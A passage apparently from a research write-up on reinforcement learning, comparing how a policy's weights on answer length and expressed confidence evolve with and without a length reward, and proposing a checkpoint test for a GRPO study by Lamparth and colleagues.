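| Reward | Weight on length at t = 1 | Weight on confidence at t = 1 | Final weight on length | Final weight on confidence |
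|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence only | −0.19 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the reward for length raises the early weight on confidence by about half, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. When both features are rewarded, the early push towards longer answers also favours less confident ones, so the weight on confidence grows more slowly. Without the length reward, the policy temporarily favours shorter answers because they tend to be more confident. Someone who read the two log-ratios as rewards before training finished would wrongly conclude that removing the length reward had increased the reward for confidence and added a penalty for length.

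Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether their GRPO policies had reached the optimum after 600 steps, so this mechanism may have contributed to the rise in confidence. One could test this by taking several checkpoints from training with and without the penalty, and using each to score matched pairs that differ only in expressed confidence. If the mechanism contributed, the penalised policy's weight on confidence should at first be higher than the unpenalised policy's, and the gap should close as training continues.
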